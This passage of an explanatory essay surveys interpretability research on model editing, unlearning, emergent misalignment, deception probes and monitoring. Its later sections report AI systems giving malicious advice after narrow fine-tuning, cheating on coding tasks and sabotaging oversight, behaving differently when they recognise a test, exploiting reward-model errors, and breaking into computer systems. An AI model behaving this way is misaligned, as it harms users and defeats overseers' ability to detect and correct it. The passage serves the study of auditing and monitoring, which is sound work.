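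The result doesn't show that a general mechanism provides this direction. Suppose a model knows 1,000 mathematical techniques. There are a billion ways to apply three of them in sequence, and mathematicians have tried very few. A model could find a new proof using a separate mechanism for recognising when each technique might work, or using one general procedure for judging whether an argument is making progress. Both kinds of model might write the same proof. Heuristic neurons pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since each covers a limited set of sums but together they usually give the right answer.

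The pattern of a model's successes and failures would reveal more than its successes alone. If the model did best where the literature already contained many closely related techniques, that would suggest it relies on many specialised methods. Equally good results in fields with little written about them would make a general procedure more likely.

Mathematics is unusually easy to train for because computers can check many answers and proofs. A model that is much better at proofs than at equally difficult work in other fields may have mechanisms specific to mathematics. But a model with one general way of reasoning could show the same gap if it had learned more about mathematics than about those other fields.

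## Editing and removing single facts and skills

Developers sometimes want to correct a single outdated fact in a trained model or remove its ability to help with a dangerous task. Localized editing does this by altering a small part of the model. If a model consists of many narrow mechanisms, each edit should leave everything else unchanged, but removing a broad ability might take thousands of edits. If tasks share mechanisms, one edit could affect many tasks, including some the developer wanted to leave unchanged.

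### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later methods build on. ROME begins with causal tracing, a form of patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
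2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation from the first run.

The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with the activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP blocks had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

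They then edited one of those blocks. A block's second weight matrix, W, turns its neurons' activations into the numbers it adds to the stream. ROME treats this matrix as a memory, in which the activations for a subject are a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. These keys and values are separate from those in attention heads. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

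1. It finds the key k* by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" over many short, random openings.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. The change is "rank-one" because it only ever adds some multiple of a single vector, v* − Wk*. For another subject with key k, that multiple is

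(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This factor is 1 for the Space Needle itself. A subject with a factor of 0 is unaffected, and one with a factor of 0.3 gets 30% of the change. So even if every fact has its own key, an edit leaves other facts nearly unchanged only if the keys barely overlap.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts like this one. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately.

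| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in other wordings | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary training of one layer on the new fact | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

The edits therefore reached other wordings without spreading much to other subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark. ROME thus edits something narrower than what a person would call a fact.

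### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME's success at editing facts is weak evidence that causal tracing finds where a model stores them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and similar methods usually edit. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%.

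Facts that tracing located more strongly in layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

That comparison left little variation for tracing to explain, because almost every edit outside the last layer worked. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more that tracing could have added, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

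This can happen even if the model stores each fact in one place. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another. Suppose layer 17 raises the score of "Seattle" by 5, and an edit to layer 6 raises the score of "Paris" by 10. The model now answers "Paris", although layer 17 still stores the link to Seattle. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store any given fact, and that some of them happen to do so.

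A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored a fact. It also doesn't show that the old fact is gone, which matters little when updating the name of a country's capital but a great deal when removing dangerous knowledge.

### Facts that should change too

If an edit gives someone a different mother, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and tested for them on several thousand edits. They counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. The table gives ROME's results on GPT-2 XL, with examples based on giving the musician Prince a new brother.

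| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new brother's sibling is Prince | 27% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's brother | 38% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 38% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother, who should stay the same | 38% |

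The last row is the most worrying, because the model had answered those questions correctly before the edit. ROME failed to update facts that depended on the edit, and it damaged unrelated facts about the same subject. The edits did carry over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 87% of the time with every method and model.

Facts about well-known subjects were especially hard to update consistently. On GPT-J, ROME got 54% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts but under 6% for facts about well-known subjects, which have many more related facts to update.

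Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights alone and simply beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. These models can evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact is in the text. They have general mechanisms for combining facts, but ROME doesn't put the new fact where those mechanisms can make full use of it.

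The failures may also occur because a model learned the consequences of a fact separately. If it was trained on text saying that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister, it does not have to infer this from who their mother is, so changing the mother may not change its answer about the sister. The swap of France for China in Claude was different because it replaced the subject of every question instead of one fact about that subject.

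*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which needn't match the connections people see between facts. We would expect this from ROME's formula, because any subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's key gets part of the edit. Logical consequences remain a problem for newer methods, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls them the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

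### Making thousands of edits

ROME was designed for one edit at a time, and its side effects build up as edits accumulate. A successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers, but it also damages the model when developers keep adding batches of edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting edits to directions that other facts don't use. They put the keys of facts to protect into a matrix K₀, and adjust each proposed change Δ with a projection P chosen so that

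ΔP K₀ = 0, and therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The protected keys then produce exactly the same values as before. Suppose there are only two dimensions and the one protected key is (1, 0). The adjusted edit acts only on the second number in any key, so it can still change a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) but not one with the key (2, 0).

In practice the protection is only approximate. Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 facts, far more than the number of dimensions, so the protected keys may have some component along every direction. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if their components along it are small. These are its results on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits.

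| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in other wordings | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

AlphaEdit was clearly better than the older methods, but it still changed the model's answers about many similar subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98%. Nobody has explained this recovery, and it may be an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B recovered only to 69%. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1, and it got much worse at identifying which requests to refuse.

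The method's success also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that it fails on Gemma 2 because that model rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added unchanged. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when they scored well, but couldn't tell whether the editing or a bug in the code caused this.

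Standard tests can overstate how well even a single edit works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared them with more realistic tests on a Llama 2 chat model. On one set of questions, ROME's success rate was 96% in the standard test and 59% in the realistic one. MEMIT's rate fell from 93% to 55%, and the rate for MEND, which trains a second network to make the edits, fell from 94% to 33%. Standard tests often give the model the earlier tokens of the right answer when scoring the later ones, which a user can't do.

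These results are consistent with facts having their own representations. Thousands of facts can have separate keys but share a matrix, so large changes to some facts eventually disturb the others. Editing research therefore supports the narrow view's claim that models store many distinct associations, but not the idea that each association has its own physical location in the network.

### Removing a skill

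A skill might be easier to remove than a fact, because every task that uses the skill may depend on the same few parts of the model. Bair and colleagues found that disabling five attention heads severely damaged maths, and that the damage carried over to other tests of the same skill. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling heads found with school word problems lowered scores on plain arithmetic by 60 points, and disabling heads found with arithmetic lowered scores on word problems by 37 points. Disabling five heads for swearing reduced swearing by 80 points and average scores on general tests by only half a point.

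Code was harder to remove from that model. Disabling its five coding heads lowered scores on two programming tests by only 12 and 16 points. The researchers had even less success with hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which developers would most like to remove. No method they tried on Llama-3.1-8B caused a large drop, and the heads for the three subjects overlapped.

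This difference makes sense if attention heads mostly move and select information. Disabling the heads that deliver numbers can prevent a whole class of calculations, but thousands of facts about pathogens may not all depend on the same few heads. Li and Subramani also warn that many components matter to unrelated tasks, so disabling one to remove a dangerous skill could damage useful ones.

### Removing what the model has memorised

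In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) started from the weights instead of a particular skill. They wanted to remove weights that help the model recite passages from its training text and see which other abilities suffered.

Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, because all of them depend on it. Another has a curvature of 100 on one of those texts, a memorised passage, and 0 on the rest. The second direction is far more important for that passage, but its average curvature is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those that matter for only a few texts.

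Measuring every direction exactly would take far too much computation, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ c(i, j) u(i) v(j)ᵀ

where each piece reads from one input direction, v(j), and writes to one output direction, u(i). They estimated its curvature as

curvature(i, j) ≈ λ(i) × μ(j)

where μ(j) measures how active the input direction is on ordinary text, and λ(i) measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public.

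The original model could complete nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word. After the edit, it could complete 3.4% of them and 16% of a separate set of historical quotations. Another method, trained on examples of memorised text, did nearly as well on the training passages but left the model able to recite 60% of the quotations. Both edits also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

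Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths that involves a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Some of the edited model's mistakes were specific. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on the largest cities of countries.

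These results are some of the best evidence for a mixture of narrow and general mechanisms. Logic seems to rely on widely used directions, while rare facts seem to rely on seldom-used ones. This fits both the core-and-specialists view and Samuels's picture of a general reasoner with a large library.

Results for arithmetic are harder to interpret, because a direction with low average curvature matters for little of the text but may still serve several subjects. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found work on calendars as well as sums, yet most sentences don't require addition. A mechanism that handles varied content can therefore look narrow by this measure. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether the edit removed memorised sums or directions needed for precise calculation.

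Logic may have survived the edit partly because attention heads, which the edit left untouched, play a large part in finding an answer in the prompt or matching a fact to a rule. The edit changed only MLP blocks, in three layers chosen because editing them reduced recitation.

### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is the deliberate removal of knowledge or skills from a trained model. The removed knowledge often returns after a little further training, sometimes even when that training is on something else. This suggests that many methods block access to the knowledge but leave much of it in the weights, just as an edit to layer 6 can override a fact stored in layer 17.

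Michaud and colleagues retrained their small networks after removing neurons, but too briefly to teach a compound skill from scratch. So when an unwanted skill came back, part of its mechanism must have survived the removal.

They got a more lasting result by first training the network on only the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty on the weights of every neuron:

penalty = Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights)

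The sum runs over all the neurons. Weights of 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they belong to the same neuron but 7 if they belong to different ones, so the penalty encourages the network to use fewer neurons. Afterwards the researchers could remove more neurons, and the unwanted skill no longer came back. But the penalty may have erased the unwanted skill rather than moved the two skills into separate neurons, since nothing in the extra training rewarded the network for keeping the unwanted one.

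### Building models that come apart

Instead of searching a finished model for removable parts, developers can try to create them during training. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, lets selected text change only selected weights. In its simplest form, each weight w changes by

Δw = −η × m(w, x) × ∂L/∂w

where m(w, x) is 1 if text x may change that weight and 0 if it may not. A developer could send everything about dangerous viruses to one part of the network and delete that part before release. If the separation worked, little of the knowledge would remain elsewhere to recover. Later versions of the method pursue the same goal in language models.

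The developer has to decide in advance what to separate, and then label enough of the training text. The labels may not need to be perfect, because once a part of the model has begun to specialise in a subject, it can also learn from related text that nobody labelled. But subjects overlap. Explaining a vaccine takes much the same biology as explaining a virus, so the developer must either let both parts learn it or risk losing it when one part is deleted.

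Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a design presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, divides a model into much broader parts, with separate modules for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. The modules are loosely based on networks in the brain. A short early stage of training gives each module its speciality, and a learned switch then sends each token to a module. Removing a module mainly harms performance on the matching kind of task. The model also did at least as well on reasoning tests as comparable models without specialised modules, so a broad division needn't make a model less capable. However, the model must store all four modules, even though each token uses only one of them in a layer.

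The need to impose separate mechanisms through training is some evidence that ordinary models lack them, but it is not conclusive. If dangerous knowledge already had its own neurons, deleting those neurons would be enough. But Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons in ordinary models, and skills can also be separate in a form that is hard to delete, as when they use different directions in the same neurons. Training might then only move an existing division to where deletion is easier.

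How much worse a model performs when its skills are forced apart would be better evidence than the need to force them apart. Suppose two skills each require 100 neurons of their own and 50 that they can share. A network that shares them needs 250 neurons, while one that keeps the skills separate needs 300. If the skills had nothing in common, separating them would require no extra neurons. Researchers could train models of the same size with and without a forced division and compare their performance. A large drop in the divided models would suggest that the undivided ones reuse a lot of machinery, provided that no other way of dividing the skills worked better.

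## What each answer implies for monitoring and auditing

A developer who can't cleanly remove a harmful tendency can still try to detect it. But an audit covers only a small part of what a model does. If a developer tests a model for deception in 5 of 20 areas, such as coding and medical advice, and finds none, the audit's value depends on how well that result carries over to the other 15.

If deception consists of local habits, and each area independently has a 10% chance of having one, the chance that at least one of the 15 untested areas has one is

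1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

The chance was also 79% before the audit, so the clean results say nothing about those areas. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a single tendency to deceive in all 20 areas, and each test has an even chance of exposing it. Five clean tests lower the 10% to

(0.1 × 0.5⁵) / (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

The drawback is that any shared tendency the tests miss affects every area.

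| View | What one detector could cover | Where one fault would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One kind of situation | Hardly beyond that situation |
| General | Most situations | Most situations |
| Core-and-specialists | Plans that pass through the core, but not habits inside a specialist | Everywhere if the fault is in the core, one kind of task if it is in a specialist |
| Reuse | Every situation that uses the monitored part | Tasks that use the faulty part, whatever their subjects |

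### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The best evidence that misbehaviour can have a shared cause comes from an unexpected result that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

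*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that didn't have this effect: secure code, and insecure code presented as educational. The second is especially informative because a model that had merely learned to write flawed code should have reacted the same way to both kinds of insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, asking each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four.

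Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the work to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per subject, each with one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong answer. They tested the trained models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

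In every subject tested, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment and training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered someone who needed money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

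The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples do. This suggests that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour in general, and that training strengthened it.

Training can change a model much more than it needs to. A model can get better at giving bad car advice either by learning a new habit for cars or by strengthening something that already produces bad advice of all kinds. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites research showing that the broad solution is easier for the model. Harmless data had a similar effect when training on outdated names for birds caused unexpected shifts in the identity a model adopted.

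### One persona or several?

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

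Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers. They think that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also do other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads. A "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in the reasoning models' written reasoning.

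The increase in this one feature's activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever subject they had been trained on. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had picked the feature from those that became more active in nine of the misaligned models. But the feature also gave early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The main test didn't detect misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

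It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who relied on the main test alone would have missed these changes.

However, the ten features differ in their effects. Adding the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. So a monitor that tracked only the toxic persona would probably miss some kinds of misbehaviour.

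Retraining the model that had learned from insecure code on fewer than 200 examples of secure code or correct health advice almost eliminated its broad misalignment. Yet the copy retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code therefore seem partly separate, and a developer could remove the first without fully removing the second.

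A persona feature is also only part of the mechanism for misbehaving. Like the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found, it may trigger behavior that other parts of the model carry out. Planning a bank robbery and writing a security flaw require different knowledge, even if the same feature makes both more likely. This is closer to the core-and-specialists view than to a purely general one.

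The misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations on test questions before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterward. The changes that training made to activations on its own examples overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on the test questions. This overlap supports a shared cause, but how much that cause affects an answer seems to depend on how the model already tended to respond to the question.

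These experiments may exaggerate how far an ordinary fault would spread. Developers rarely train a model only on thousands of bad answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument that researchers should mix in harmless data to make such tests more realistic. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

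A smaller experiment at Anthropic found a shared cause for one kind of wrong answer in a model that had no special training. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the user first mentioned a harmful purpose. Features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. One feature therefore accounts for most of the withheld answers, at least when the questions all have the same format.

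### How well deception probes transfer

If a model represents deception in the same way everywhere, a detector trained in one setting should work in others. The usual detector is a linear probe, which calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is an activation, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. The probe in effect looks for a single direction that separates the two.

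*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes on several kinds of deception. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108 over the same baseline.

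The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. With enough probes to choose from, some will do well on a particular kind of deception by luck. But luck isn't the whole explanation, because on artificial data, probes chosen in advance for a known kind of deception also often beat the baseline.

These results favour the narrow view, though not by much. System prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes did, far more than the choice of layer or training data. A probe may therefore detect something specific to its instructions, such as the tone of a character told to lie, and miss a more general representation of deception that the model also has. Deception is also a broad category. Inventing a fact and leaving one out may have little in common inside a model, even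 if each uses a mechanism that works on every subject.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the company's researchers were mostly wrong to expect more general probes from sparse autoencoders. They had thought that a probe built from a few understandable features would be less likely to rely on accidental details of its training examples.

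The persona and probe results are compatible. Wang and colleagues compared whole models before and after training, averaging over many answers, while a deception probe has to classify a single answer from a model whose general character hasn't changed. A tendency that is clear in an average might be hard to detect in any one answer. The toxic persona feature can tell models apart, but this doesn't establish that it can detect individual lies by an otherwise well-behaved model, which would be useful to know.

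For now, a developer worried about a particular behavior, such as a model lying about its test results, should probably use a probe made to detect that behavior. If a general probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is honest.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe tests only for what researchers have already thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method, developed by Anthropic and used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

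A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and measure their success by

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

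A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The same fault had shown up in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, so tracing the Russian reply helped explain those cases too.

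Another case looked like deception but probably wasn't. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions did not refer to deception until the model gave its answer. A separate analysis showed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and attended more to that than to the calculator. The cause seems to be a fairly local habit of preferring its own arithmetic. If so, there was no deceptive plan for a general monitor to detect.

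The method was particularly useful for detecting evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents its situation as a test. This matters for audits because a model might behave better in tests than in real use. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, while *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

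Because nobody can check directly whether the model "believed" it was being tested, the researchers changed the situation and checked whether the measurements moved as expected. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered measured awareness of being tested, or left it unchanged, in all 11 evaluations they tried. But the method doesn't reliably measure how much awareness there is. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it.

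The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other methods.

Their experiment most relevant to generality used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. The model had learned 47 odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. All of them exploited supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The researchers had AI agents investigate the model and try to find the common cause.

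Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoders often produced descriptions that linked a habit to known errors in reward models. They didn't help the agents find many more habits, but a developer who knew the common cause would know what other habits to look for.

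This shows that a tool can find a shared motive when there is one, but Anthropic built this model around one, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary misbehaviour has shared motives. The result also depended on the layer. Two thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions covered individual habits but not what they had in common. This is another case where the choice of what to examine can make the same model look narrow or general.

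Natural language autoencoders can work even if deception has more than one mechanism, but the relevant information must be present in the activation they read, in a form that another copy of the model can put into words. They are therefore better suited to finding goals and beliefs that many parts of a model share, like the contents of the J-space, than a narrow habit whose purpose the model never represents.

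### Two teams change their priorities

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain models completely, so that nothing dangerous would be missed. This would be much easier if a few general mechanisms produced most of a model's behavior. If there are millions of narrow ones, even a complete list might be too long to use.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test. Its reasons included disappointing progress, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders, and the tendency of models to compensate when researchers disable a part. These are mostly problems with the tools, so the shift isn't much evidence that models consist of many narrow mechanisms. A model with a few general mechanisms could cause the same problems if each mechanism spanned many layers.

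Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for evaluation awareness by comparing the activations for just two prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This method required Claude's awareness to depend on roughly the same direction in different tests, but the researchers didn't need to understand how Claude recognised a test. The practical approach can therefore rely on a general mechanism that nobody has described.

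In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risks from AI. Who is right depends partly on how models work. Modest methods are more likely to be enough if developers can detect most dangerous behaviour from a few shared representations. Otherwise, they may need a deeper theory to work out where else to look.

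Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had moved from fully decomposing models towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One priority is to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who read only what these models write may therefore miss more.

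Another priority is to find the causes of particular incidents, including cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems. Google DeepMind has a similar aim, which it calls the science of misalignment. Such investigations work under any of the four views because they start from something the model did. But on the narrow view, explaining one break-in would help prevent only similar ones, whereas a shared cause could also explain misbehaviour unrelated to computer security.

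Monitoring for unspoken misalignment depends more heavily on shared representations, because a monitor has to detect misbehaviour in situations its developers never saw. Developers can test this ability by building a monitor without examples of one kind of misbehaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks, and then checking whether it catches that kind anyway. If it usually catches whichever kind they leave out, they have some reason to trust it with new ones. If it usually fails, they will need a separate monitor for each kind, and will have to think of each kind in advance.
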